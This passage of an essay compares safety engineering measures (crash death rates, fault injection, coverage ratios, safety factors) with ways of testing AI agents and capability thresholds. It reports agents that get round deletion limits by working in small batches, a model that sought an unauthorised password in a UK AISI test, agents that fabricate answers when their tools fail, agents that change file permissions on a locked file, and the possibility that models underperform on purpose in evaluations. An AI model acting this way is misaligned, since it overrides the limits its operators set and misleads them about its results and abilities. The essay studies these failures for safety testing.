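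A death rate of zero can be due to chance, because a model can enter the list with as few as 100,000 vehicle-years of use. With that much use, a model of average risk would have 3.7 expected deaths and a 2.5% chance of none. Large luxury SUVs as a class have a rate of 10 deaths per million vehicle-years, so a typical one would have one expected death and a 37% chance of none. IIHS considers rates for whole classes more reliable than rates for single models.

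Unlike front crash ratings, death rates can be compared between a minicar and a large SUV, because they include deaths in crashes between the two. They can also cover harm to drivers of other vehicles, as with the very large pickups in the first section. A barrier test can't measure that harm because it involves no other driver. The average death rate for drivers of other vehicles is 53, higher than the rate for a model's own drivers, probably because many of the other vehicles were older and protected people less well. For one version of the Ram 3500 pickup, the rate for drivers of other vehicles is 204.

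IIHS adjusts the death rates only for the driver's age and sex, so they still reflect all the other differences that a crash test removes. For example, the two-wheel-drive and four-wheel-drive versions of the Volkswagen Atlas share a crash rating, and their drivers die at similar rates, 5 and 7 per million. Yet the death rate for drivers of other vehicles that crash with them is 94 for the two-wheel-drive version and 13 for the four-wheel-drive version. This gap may come from where and how people drive the two versions, or from chance because the numbers are small, but it is unlikely to come from the bodywork.

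The average driver death rate has also risen, from 28 for 2011 models to 36 for 2017 models, IIHS's *Driver death rates by make and model* shows, and it is 37 for 2023 models. Meanwhile, the share of cars with a good small overlap rating rose from about a tenth to nearly all. Better protection in a crash does not stop people from driving more, driving faster or colliding with heavier vehicles. Someone with only one of these measures might conclude that the crash tests were useless or that the roads had become safer.

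### Crashes that did not happen

Crash avoidance is harder to measure because a crash that a driver avoids usually leaves no record. Researchers need to know each car's exposure, meaning how much opportunity it had to crash, but they rarely know how far it travelled or on what roads. They usually count a type of crash that the device can't influence and use that count as a stand-in for exposure.

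Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, used this method on fatal crashes. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels or cuts engine power when a car starts to skid away from the path the driver is steering. Kahane compared the same models just before and just after they got the system. For the stand-in, he used crashes between vehicles in which the car was, for example, stationary, hit from behind, or on a dry road with a driver who was not at fault. Cars without the system had 1,437 of these crashes and 353 rollovers. Cars with it had 986 and 98. If the system did nothing, the second group should have had

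986 × 353 ÷ 1,437 ≈ 242 rollovers

It had 98, a reduction of about 60%. For all fatal single-vehicle crashes except those that hit pedestrians and cyclists, the reduction was 38% for cars and 56% for pickups, SUVs and vans. In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) studied crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found that the system reduced the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7%.

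Antilock brakes looked just as promising on the test track. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second so the wheels don't lock, and expert drivers could steer while braking and stop sooner on many surfaces. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) covers crashes from 1995 to 2007 and reports almost no net effect on fatal ones. Cars with antilock brakes had 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but 9% more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road, and 34% more on wet, snowy or icy roads, where the brakes should have helped most. The record is somewhat better than the one Evans described, because the brakes reduced crashes of all severities by 6% in cars.

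Nobody has convincingly explained the extra run-off-road crashes. Drivers at first didn't know that they had to keep pressing the pedal, and the increase was 28% in the early 1990s, before a public campaign taught them to. An increase remained after the campaign, so this can't be the full explanation. Other studies suggested that people drive faster when they have antilock brakes, and NHTSA ran an on-road experiment with instrumented cars to investigate. In 2009, Kahane and Dang of NHTSA still had no convincing explanation.

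The argument about self-paced driving may explain the contrast between the two devices. Antilock brakes need the driver to press hard and keep steering, and the driver feels them working. Stability control acts by itself, often without the driver noticing, and drivers can't easily offset a safety gain they don't know about by driving less carefully. This explanation is a guess, and another possible reason is that stability control acts more directly on the loss of control that sends cars off the road.

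The best current evidence concerns automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the driver fails to. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. Vehicles with the system ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than those without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with a moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. The records show which vehicles had the system but not whether the driver had switched it off, so these figures compare vehicles with and without the system installed, regardless of whether it was on.

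The stand-in for exposure was being hit from behind, which a car's own automatic brakes should not affect. If automatic braking made cars stop more abruptly and so get hit more often, the cars would seem to have had more exposure than they did, and the system would look better than it is. PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage to support the method. It also used the same stand-in crashes at every level of injury. Comparing serious crashes only with serious crashes would have been a mistake, because the system turns some serious crashes into minor ones. Automatic braking is therefore only partly a form of crash avoidance. A car that slows from 40 to 20 miles an hour before it hits something still crashes, but with a quarter of the energy.

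Engineers can test crash avoidance on a track by fixing the approach instead of the crash. Since 2024 IIHS has driven cars toward stationary targets at 31, 37 and 43 miles an hour and scored how much the car slows and how early it warns the driver. Drivers on real roads keep meeting cases that the fixed approach left out. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that crash avoidance systems reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but with trucks by 38% and with motorcycles by 41%. The 2024 test includes a motorcycle target and a truck trailer. PARTS found that vehicles that detect pedestrians had only 8.5% fewer injury crashes with people outside a vehicle.

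### An agent that has already made the mistake

For the maintenance agent from the first section, crash avoidance corresponds to how often it issues a harmful command, and crashworthiness corresponds to how much damage the command does. A tester can measure the damage without waiting for the agent to issue such a command, by issuing it from the agent's account on a copy of the company's systems and seeing what is lost.

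Suppose that the company has 2 million past orders, takes 60 new ones an hour, and keeps records on 100,000 customers. One set-up has no limits on the agent and makes a backup at 2 a.m. The other refuses any command that deletes more than 1,000 rows or sends out more than 500 records, and makes hourly backups that the agent can't reach. The tester issues each command at 5 p.m. (all the figures are invented):

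| Scripted error | No limits, nightly backup | Limits per command, hourly backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all orders in one command | 900 orders lost | None lost |
| Send out the customer list in one command | 100,000 records leaked | None leaked |
| Delete all orders in batches of 1,000 | 900 orders lost | Up to 60 orders lost |
| Send out the customer list in batches of 500 | 100,000 records leaked | 100,000 records leaked |

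The agent's competence doesn't affect these numbers. A strong model and a weak one would lose the same orders, just as a sports car and a family car reach the barrier at the same speed. The result also still applies after the company replaces the model, as long as the permissions and backups stay the same.

Testers would face the weight problem too. If they run the same script against every company's agent, as in the side test, they can compare all the results. If they run the worst command that each agent's own permissions allow, the test is harder on agents with more access, as the front test is on heavier cars, so they can fairly compare only agents with similar access. The log can serve the same purpose as the greasepaint. If a script leaves the backups alone but the log shows that the agent's account had permission to delete them, a tester should mark that down even though nothing was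 lost.

In the first section's calculation, cutting the repair time from 40 hours to 4 would reduce the expected loss from 2 hours a month to 0.2. The company could cancel that gain, as drivers do, by giving the agent ten times as many tasks on the live database. Safeguards may differ as the two braking devices did. A database that blocks large deletions works automatically, while a message asking a colleague to approve the deletion works only if the colleague reads it.

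The last two rows of the table resemble the small overlap test, since deleting in smaller batches avoids the limits much as a corner crash misses the crumple zone. The analogy breaks down because a car hits its weak corner only by accident. An agent whose large deletion fails may try smaller ones simply to finish the task, and a more capable agent is more likely to think of this. An agent may also go beyond its limits and look for a password that nobody meant it to have, as Claude Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's test.

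A scripted test therefore measures the damage from expected kinds of errors. To find out how well the limits hold against an agent that looks for ways around them, the tester has to let an agent try. The result depends on how capable that agent is, so the company has to repeat the test whenever it installs a better one.

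## Cause faults on purpose and record how the system fails

The scripted errors in the last section measure the damage a harmful command does after an agent issues it. Engineers who build brake controllers and emergency shutdown systems often script an earlier event, the fault that could lead to the harm. In a method called fault injection, they break part of a working system on purpose and record how the rest responds.

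### One flipped bit

A controller is a small computer that runs a machine, for example by setting the pressure in a car's brakes. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in its memory. If the memory holds a pressure of 20 as an eight-bit number and the highest bit flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 148.

Testers can find out what the controller would do next in four steps:

1. They write a fault list. Each entry names a bit and the moment when it will flip.
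2. They run the controller with no fault and save the result for comparison.
3. They run it again, pause the program one clock cycle before the chosen moment, flip the bit and let the program continue.
4. They record whether the controller detected the fault, whether it reached a safe state, and how long that took.

*Trikarenos* (2024) reports a test of this kind on a chip with three processor cores that run the same program, so that two can outvote a faulty third. The testers flipped bits in a simulation of the chip and recorded whether each run gave a correct result, gave a wrong result or never finished. They also looked for wrong values that remained in the chip but had not yet done any harm. Other testers put a real chip in the beam of a particle accelerator, the most widely accepted physical method according to the survey *Dependability in Embedded Systems* (2024).

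Reaction time matters because a fault can cause harm before the controller responds. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, so a controller that needs two seconds to release a jammed brake may release it after the car has spun.

The right safe state depends on the machine. Rausand points out in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. A factory press is safe once it stops, but an aircraft in flight is not. A *fail-safe* system goes to a safe state when a part breaks, usually by shutting down. A *fail-operational* system keeps doing its job despite the fault. A system with *graceful degradation* keeps running with reduced service, as when a car limits its speed after a sensor fails.

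In a blade-off test, the manufacturer runs a complete jet engine on a test stand at its maximum permitted speed and cuts a fan blade loose, usually with a small explosive charge. American certification rules require the engine to contain the damage, not catch fire, and stay on its mountings for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage shuts it down sooner. Thrust and fuel consumption don't affect the result. An engine that passes is fail-safe, and the airliner is fail-operational if it can keep flying on its other engine.

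### Four ratios

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics from the International Electrotechnical Commission, turns such results into numbers. In the edition that IEC (1999) drafted and has since revised, engineers list every way each component can fail and estimate how often each failure happens. A failure is safe if it shuts the system down or has no effect on safety, and dangerous if it stops the system from protecting anyone. The engineers then estimate how many of the dangerous failures the system's own diagnostic tests will detect, and calculate:

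diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failures ÷ all dangerous failures

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) ÷ all failures

Suppose a controller has 1,000 failures per billion hours, of which 600 are safe and 400 are dangerous. Its tests detect 360 of the dangerous ones. Its diagnostic coverage is 360/400, or 0.9, and its safe failure fraction is (600 + 360)/1,000, or 0.96.

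ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, uses two related ratios, one for single-point and residual faults and one for latent faults. A single-point fault causes danger by itself because no safety mechanism covers it. A residual fault causes danger because it gets past the mechanism that should have caught it. A latent fault, such as a dead warning circuit, does no harm alone, but it goes unnoticed and leaves the car unprotected against the next fault.

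single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual faults) ÷ all faults

latent-fault metric = 1 − latent faults ÷ (all faults − single-point − residual faults)

ISO (2018) gives these targets for its more demanding hazard classes, of which D is the highest:

| Hazard class | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
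| D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

A steering controller has 1,000 faults per billion hours. Of these, 40 are single-point or residual, and 144 of the other 960 are latent. The controller scores 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%, on the single-point metric and 1 − 144/960, or 85%, on the latent-fault metric. It meets both targets for class B but misses the single-point target for class C.

Improving the product's ordinary performance does not directly raise any of the four ratios. Each ratio compares failures only with other failures, so stopping distance, speed and output are not part of the calculation. A new brake program that shortens the stopping distance by five metres leaves the controller's coverage at 360 out of 400. Better performance can affect the ratios indirectly, for instance if it needs a faster chip with more memory that faults can corrupt, but the ratios could then rise or fall.

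All four ratios would stay the same if every kind of failure became twice as common, so ISO separately limits how often dangerous failures may happen. The safe failure fraction counts a needless shutdown as a safe failure, so a plant that stopped every week could score very well. A designer could also raise the fraction by adding parts that fail harmlessly. Another 1,000 safe failures would lift the first controller from 0.96 to 0.98, with the same 40 dangerous failures still undetected. ISO therefore counts only safety-related parts and requires a review to check that nobody has padded the total.

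### 990 faults out of 1,000

Fault injection tests the coverage estimates used in the calculations above. IEC requires it wherever a system needs coverage of 90% or more.

Suppose that testers inject 1,000 faults, each of which would be dangerous if nothing caught it, and the controller handles 990. Its coverage is 0.99. If dangerous faults occur once in 100,000 hours, the rate at which they go undetected is

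1/100,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1/10,000,000

or once in 10 million hours. With only ten misses, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true figure could be anywhere between once in 21 million hours and once in 5.5 million.

Testers have to leave out harmless faults when they calculate coverage. In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024), about 93.6% of the faults injected into a chip's configuration memory did not change the output of the neural network running on it. If 936 of the 1,000 faults were harmless in the same way and the controller caught 54 of the other 64, it would still have survived 990 faults. But its coverage of dangerous faults would be 0.84, and one dangerous fault would go undetected every 640,000 hours.

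Showing that coverage is high takes many faults. If the true coverage is 0.9999, the chance of *n* faults without a miss is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. Testers who want 95% confidence that coverage is at least 0.9999 therefore need about 30,000 faults with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss. They can do this with a simulated chip, but an engine maker can't destroy 30,000 engines. It tests the failure of the most critical blade instead, which shows whether the engine survives that failure but doesn't measure the share of failures it would survive.

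### Faults that nobody listed

The main objection to fault injection is that the result holds only for the faults on the list. It also depends on the proportion of each type. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 faults were memory errors, all of which the controller handled, and 50 were power-supply faults, of which it handled 40. If power-supply faults make up half of the dangerous faults in real use, coverage in use is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. A dangerous fault then goes undetected once in a million hours, ten times as often as the test suggested.

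Practitioners correct the proportions with field data. ISO accepts failure rates calculated from parts that customers return, with a confidence level of at least 70%. Engineers look for faults that nobody has seen yet through systematic hazard analysis, listing every way each component of the design could fail and what would follow. Software engineers can also collect faults from live systems. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) describes a tool that builds its faults from errors that occur in normal operation, whereas earlier tools used random errors or ones that developers had thought of.

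The timing of a fault also matters. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) argues that bit flips at random moments mostly occur when nothing dangerous is happening on the road, and proposes triggering them in hazardous situations. Testers find more failures that way, but they can no longer estimate the failure rate on the road directly from their results.

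These answers work less well for design mistakes, such as a wrong specification, which produce the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. IEC says that a quantitative analysis for avoiding such failures is impossible. Most errors of an AI model are closer to design mistakes than to a flipped bit. Engineers can list every bit in a memory but not every way a model has learned something wrong, so coverage has no good equivalent for faults inside the model. Testers can still put faults into the model's inputs.

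### Agents with broken tools

The easiest place to put a fault is in an agent's tools, the programs it calls to read files, search databases or send requests. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every reply that an agent's tools give, then runs the agent again with one reply altered. A developer can try a fix and rerun the agent against the same fault. Of five agents, the best passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout faults from as low as 30% to 100%, but when a tool returned out-of-date data, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever the fix.

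A timeout produces an error message, but an out-of-date value looks like any other value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents noticed each kind of failure in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those where the tool gave a believable but false value. The second figure overstates how well they detected false values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool worked properly. An instruction to check every result made no difference in the two models that received it.

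Kraishan also found that comparing a test run with a fault-free run, which is simple for a controller, is unreliable for an agent. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With timeouts, renamed parameters or wrong values, the match rate was between 59% and 61%, which is within ordinary variation. Only removing a tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%. A tester who treated one fault-free run as the correct result would have blamed the faults for differences that also occur without them.

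Comparing an agent's answer with one from a clean run also doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and reports a fault from one that invents an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded the answers from 2,100 runs with nine types of fault as correct, as honest failures (the agent said that it could not get the data or gave no result), or as fabricated. The last column below adds correct answers and honest failures, the closest equivalent to coverage.

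| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated | Correct or honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

Claude Haiku found the right answer almost twice as often as the larger Llama model, but the two avoided making up an answer equally often. Four agents are too few to show that finding answers and not making them up are unrelated, and the agents that ranked best and worst on one also ranked best and worst on the other. None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, so I would put more weight on the pattern than on the percentages.

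An agent that always answered "data unavailable" would score 100% in the last column, just as the plant that stops every week has a good safe failure fraction. Testers therefore need to report this score next to results on working tools. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate with faults by its normal success rate. An agent that falls from 80% to 76% scores 0.95, and so does one that falls from 40% to 38%. Most of the 15 models they tested scored close to the maximum, but most of the faults produced error messages.

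A single success rate can hide the effect of faults if the agent gets several attempts. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls fail or slow down. Agents still succeeded at least once in three attempts about as often as before, but succeeded on all three much less often. This is expected, because if success on one attempt falls from 90% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in three falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%, while the chance of three successes falls from 73% to 34%. The chance of succeeding on all three is the more relevant measure for a company whose agent gets one attempt at the live database.

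### Orders with something missing

Testers can also put faults in the instructions instead of the tools. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks, gives the agent a way to ask the user, and measures how often it asks and how much each question improves the result. A tester could tell the maintenance agent to clear out the old tables without saying which tables are old, and count how often the agent asks before it deletes anything.

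According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, models tend to invent a missing value when they should ask for it. In *AmbiBench* (2026), an agent that operates a phone completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones, because it had no way to ask. An agent that was worse at carrying out clear instructions did better than stronger ones on ambiguous tasks once it could ask questions.

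How often an agent asks questions depends partly on the harness, the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that the rate of asking varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 percentage points). A company may therefore be able to make its agent ask more often without changing the model, which is independence in design. This may improve safety less than the company hopes, because *AM-Bench* estimated that answers to the agents' questions would mostly help them finish tasks and do little to stop them breaking rules.

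### Noticing is partly a capability

A brake controller can use a separate circuit or test routine to detect faults, and improving the brakes does not improve that detection. An agent, however, uses the same model to notice faults and to do its job. For example, it needs to know something about fuel tanks to recognize that a reading above the tank's capacity must be wrong. Noticing faults that produce no error message is therefore a capability, and a score based on it should rise to some extent as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues did find that larger models were generally more robust.

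Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before acting with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their plans 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from their agents. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, an increase that a benchmark counting only correct answers would have missed.

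How an agent responds to a fault it knows about is closer to conduct, and a tester can measure it by telling the agent about the fault. Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the position of the fault fixed and changed only the tool's reply. When the tool returned incomplete data, 35.2% of runs ended in a fabricated answer, compared with 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. The rate fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for the smaller Llama model.

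Testers should define recovery before they score it. Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing the permissions counts as recovery in a test, but in a company the file may be locked because somebody decided that the agent should not read it. The fault list should state the safe response to each fault, and for a locked file that may be to stop and ask.

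Developers can also move the detection out of the agent, as engineers do with a separate circuit. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, made of a stronger model and ordinary code, that checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' replies. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Fabrication fell much less, proportionally, when data was incomplete, from 38.3% to 32.1%, because an agent that receives half the rows of a sales table and adds them up correctly reports a total that matches everything it saw.

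If a database sent the expected number of rows with each reply, a few lines of code could catch that fault, much as a checksum catches corrupted memory. Testers could measure the check's coverage by injecting faults, and the result would not depend on which model the company used. Testing with the 30,000 faults would also be practical, because the check runs in a fraction of a second, while 30,000 runs of an agent would be slow and expensive.

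## Measure the margin between strength and load

Fault injection shows what a system does after a part breaks. Engineers who design wings, bridges and buildings also measure how far a sound part is from breaking. This margin is the difference between the load the part can bear and the load it will carry in use.

### Bending a wing until it breaks

US rules for airliners define two loads. The *limit load* is the largest load expected in service. The *ultimate load* is the limit load multiplied by a *factor of safety*, which section 25.303 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Section 25.305 requires the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

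For a large airliner in a hard pull-up, the limit load is typically 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. The wings of a 200-tonne airliner must therefore carry 500 tonnes without bending permanently, and must hold 750 tonnes for three seconds, though they may stay bent afterwards.

Manufacturers check this on a real airframe. In January 1995 Boeing pulled the wings of a 777 upward in a test rig until they broke, at 154% of the limit load. In 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke at about 147%, slightly short of the required 150%. Airbus reinforced the wing and used the test data to show by calculation that the stronger version would pass. Each test broke only one airframe, so it gives very little information about how much strength varies between airframes of the same type.

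### Where 1.5 came from

*The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) reports that designers in the 1920s and early 1930s worked only from ultimate loads. They considered three situations: the start of a recovery from a dive, the end of a pull-up, and inverted flight. They spread the load over the wings and tail without accounting for aerodynamics, and they set no limit on permanent bending.

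The usual explanation for the factor of 1.5 is that the aluminium alloys of the 1930s broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress at which they began to deform permanently. A wing just strong enough to spring back from the limit load would therefore break at about 1.5 times that load, so the factor added little weight. On this account, nobody derived 1.5 from a target failure rate.

The factor has to cover unexpectedly strong gusts, metal weaker than specified, mistakes in the stress calculations, and wear, all at once. The rules for small aeroplanes in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, require an extra factor for any part whose strength is uncertain, is likely to deteriorate before the part is normally replaced, or varies appreciably because of how the part is made or inspected.

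Engineers have argued for decades about lowering the factor of 1.5. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft* (Zipay, Modlin and Larsen) notes that various spacecraft have used 1.4. *Ultimate Factor for Structural Design of Modern Fighters* (Sensburg, Bartsch and Bergmann, 1987) sets out the main arguments. Engineers can now predict loads and stresses more accurately, which favours a lower factor. But they also use that accuracy to remove material that earlier designers would have left in, so structures no longer have that hidden reserve of strength. The rule's wording in the Code of Federal Regulations has stayed the same since 1970.

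### Margins in speed

An airliner also has a margin at each end of its speed range. If it flies too slowly, its wings stall and lose much of their lift. US rules require a landing approach speed of at least 1.23 times the stall speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 110 knots must approach at about 135 knots or faster. Lift rises with the square of speed, and 1.23² is 1.51, so at the minimum approach speed the wings could produce about 1.5 times the lift they need.

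Too much speed can cause flutter, a vibration in which the passing air feeds energy into the wing or tail and may tear it apart. Manufacturers must show that the aircraft is free of flutter up to 15% beyond its design dive speed, which is above the maximum speed pilots are allowed to fly. An aircraft with a design dive speed of 400 knots must be free of flutter up to 460 knots.

### A factor is not a probability

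Suppose a batch of beams has an average strength of 150 tonnes, and the heaviest load on each beam averages 100 tonnes. The factor of safety, calculated from these averages, is 1.5. The share of beams that fail depends on how widely strength and load vary around their averages.

Call the strength *R*, the load *S*, and the margin *M* = *R* − *S*. A beam fails when *M* is below zero. The average margin is the average strength minus the average load. If strength and load vary independently, the variance of the margin (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their two variances, because a weak beam and a heavy load both use up margin. The *reliability index*, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

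β = (mean of *R* − mean of *S*) ÷ √(σ*R*² + σ*S*²)

Here σ*R* and σ*S* are the standard deviations of strength and load. If both follow a normal distribution, the margin does too, and the chance of failure is the area under the bell curve more than β standard deviations below its mean.

With a scatter of 10% in each, the standard deviations are 15 and 10:

50 ÷ √(15² + 10²) = 50 ÷ 18.03 = 2.77, or about 3 failures in 1,000

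With a scatter of 5%, they are 7.5 and 5:

50 ÷ √(7.5² + 5²) = 50 ÷ 9.01 = 5.55, or about 1 failure in 70 million

Both batches have a safety factor of 1.5, but the first fails nearly 200,000 times as often. The second batch would need a factor of only 1.22 to be as safe as the first. The "1 in 70 million" estimate depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Extreme loads are often more common than that curve predicts, and nobody tests enough beams to check the estimate.

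Wings are much safer than the first batch of beams because designers apply the aviation safety factor to more cautious figures than averages. The limit load is the highest expected load, and for critical parts designers use a strength that 99% of material samples exceed. The rule for wings sets a safety factor but no target for the chance of failure, which the rules for aircraft systems such as flight controls do set.

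### How building codes choose factors

Engineers choose the factors in modern building codes to reach a target index. The target in the Eurocodes, the European standards for structures, is about 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, or a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000. The beams with 10% scatter would need a factor of 1.77 to reach 3.8, and the beams with 5% scatter would need 1.31.

Few designers could do this calculation for every beam, so the committees that write the codes do it in advance. They work out the index of existing designs that have served well, pick a target close to it, and adjust the factors until common kinds of structure come out near the target. They also give each kind of load its own factor. American codes multiply the weight of the building by 1.2 and the weight of people and furniture, which is harder to predict, by 1.6. They then allow designers to count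 on only 90% of the calculated bending strength of a steel beam. For two beams that each carry 100 tonnes:

| Building's own weight | People and furniture | Required strength | Overall factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 t | 20 t | (1.2 × 80 + 1.6 × 20) ÷ 0.9 = 142 t | 1.42 |
| 40 t | 60 t | (1.2 × 40 + 1.6 × 60) ÷ 0.9 = 160 t | 1.60 |

The index covers only the variation the committee included and leaves out blunders. In 2007 the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people. Federal investigators found that its designers had made some of the connecting plates too thin. The bridge still stood for 40 years, until the weight added by renovations, plus the traffic and construction materials on it that day, overloaded those plates.

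### A surplus that operators can spend

A margin of this kind is surplus capability. The owner of one of the 150-tonne beams could use the surplus by raising the average load to 120 tonnes, for 20% more output. With the same 10% scatter, the index falls from 2.77 to 1.56 and the chance of failure rises from 3 in 1,000 to about 6 in 100. A test to destruction would give the same result as before, because the beam has not changed.

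Pilots face the same temptation when choosing an approach speed. Flying the approach 10% slower shortens the landing roll by about 19%, so the plane can use a shorter runway, but it cuts the lift reserve from 51% to 23%.

Strength therefore measures safety only when something limits the load. Aviation rules do this with a maximum take-off weight and a minimum approach speed, and highway departments post weight limits on bridges. Without such rules, operators can use up a stronger structure's margin by increasing the load, as drivers do when they become more skilled and drive faster.

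### An agent with skill to spare

The closest equivalent for an AI system is to give it work well below the hardest it can do. Here the load is the difficulty of the task. Designers of school examinations often put ability and difficulty on one scale, on which the chance of failure depends on the gap between them:

chance of failure = 1 ÷ (1 + e^gap)

If the maintenance agent's ability is 3 units above the difficulty of its tasks, it fails on 1 task in 21. To fail on only 1 in 10,000, it would need a gap of 9.2 units. If the company installs an agent whose ability is 2 units higher, that agent fails on 1 in 149 of the same tasks. If the company then assigns tasks that are 2 units harder, the failure rate returns to 1 in 21. The company can keep the margin only by keeping the list of permitted tasks fixed, just as a regulator fixes the permitted weight.

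This kind of margin is less trustworthy for an agent than for a beam. A beam's strength and load can both be measured in tonnes, but a task's difficulty for people may not match its difficulty for an agent. Spare ability also doesn't improve an agent's conduct, as the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack showed.

### Distance below a dangerous capability

For misuse and loss of control, AI developers choose a capability that a model should not have without strong safeguards and measure how far below it the model is, so a less capable model has a larger margin. Song and colleagues describe such thresholds, which developers often define by results on model tests, and give the example of being able to help malicious users substantially with cyberattacks. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing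 their models partly by citing upper bounds on the risk, and argues that the tests able to supply such bounds are running out.

An upper limit on a model's abilities is hard to establish. A wing that survives 150% of its limit load is at least that strong, which is what engineers need to know. Passing a test likewise shows that a model is at least that able, but the developer needs to know the most it can do. Failing the test is weak evidence of a limit, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

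Developers therefore leave a buffer and plan to act before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test after every sixfold increase. These intervals were meant to be short enough that no model could go from safe to dangerous between two tests.

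The speed of progress determines how long a margin lasts. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* combines results on many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic keeps its own version. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 on that version in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If a dangerous ability appeared at 195, a threshold chosen only for illustration, the margin would have been 19.2 points in August, 13.2 in September and 8.7 in November. At the average rate of 3.5 points a month, the remaining margin would last about two and a half months.

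This margin shrinks as models improve because the threshold stays roughly the same while the developer increases the abilities that customers pay for. Airbus could restore its margin by adding metal, but making a model more capable reduces this one. A developer can try to limit only the dangerous ability, but this is difficult when useful and harmful work require the same skills. Other people can raise the threshold, for instance by repairing software that a model might attack, so that an attack takes more skill.

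The reliability index shows how much of the problem is measurement. Suppose that the test scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that experts' uncertainty about where the danger starts has one of 5:

8.7 ÷ √(3² + 5²) = 8.7 ÷ 5.83 = 1.49

That gives a chance of about 7% that the November model is already past the threshold. Song and colleagues want better measurement so that developers will need smaller margins, and the beam calculation supports this. But halving the test error here would only reduce the 7% to about 5%, because most of the uncertainty is about the threshold. METR, which evaluates AI models, relied on this kind of margin in October 2026 when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because their capabilities were limited.

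### A limit measured in perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on capability itself. The proposed measure concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well.

Suppose that a model reads a sentence and gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that in fact come next. Its *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

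(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39

Its *perplexity* (lower is better) is e^1.39, or about 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words.

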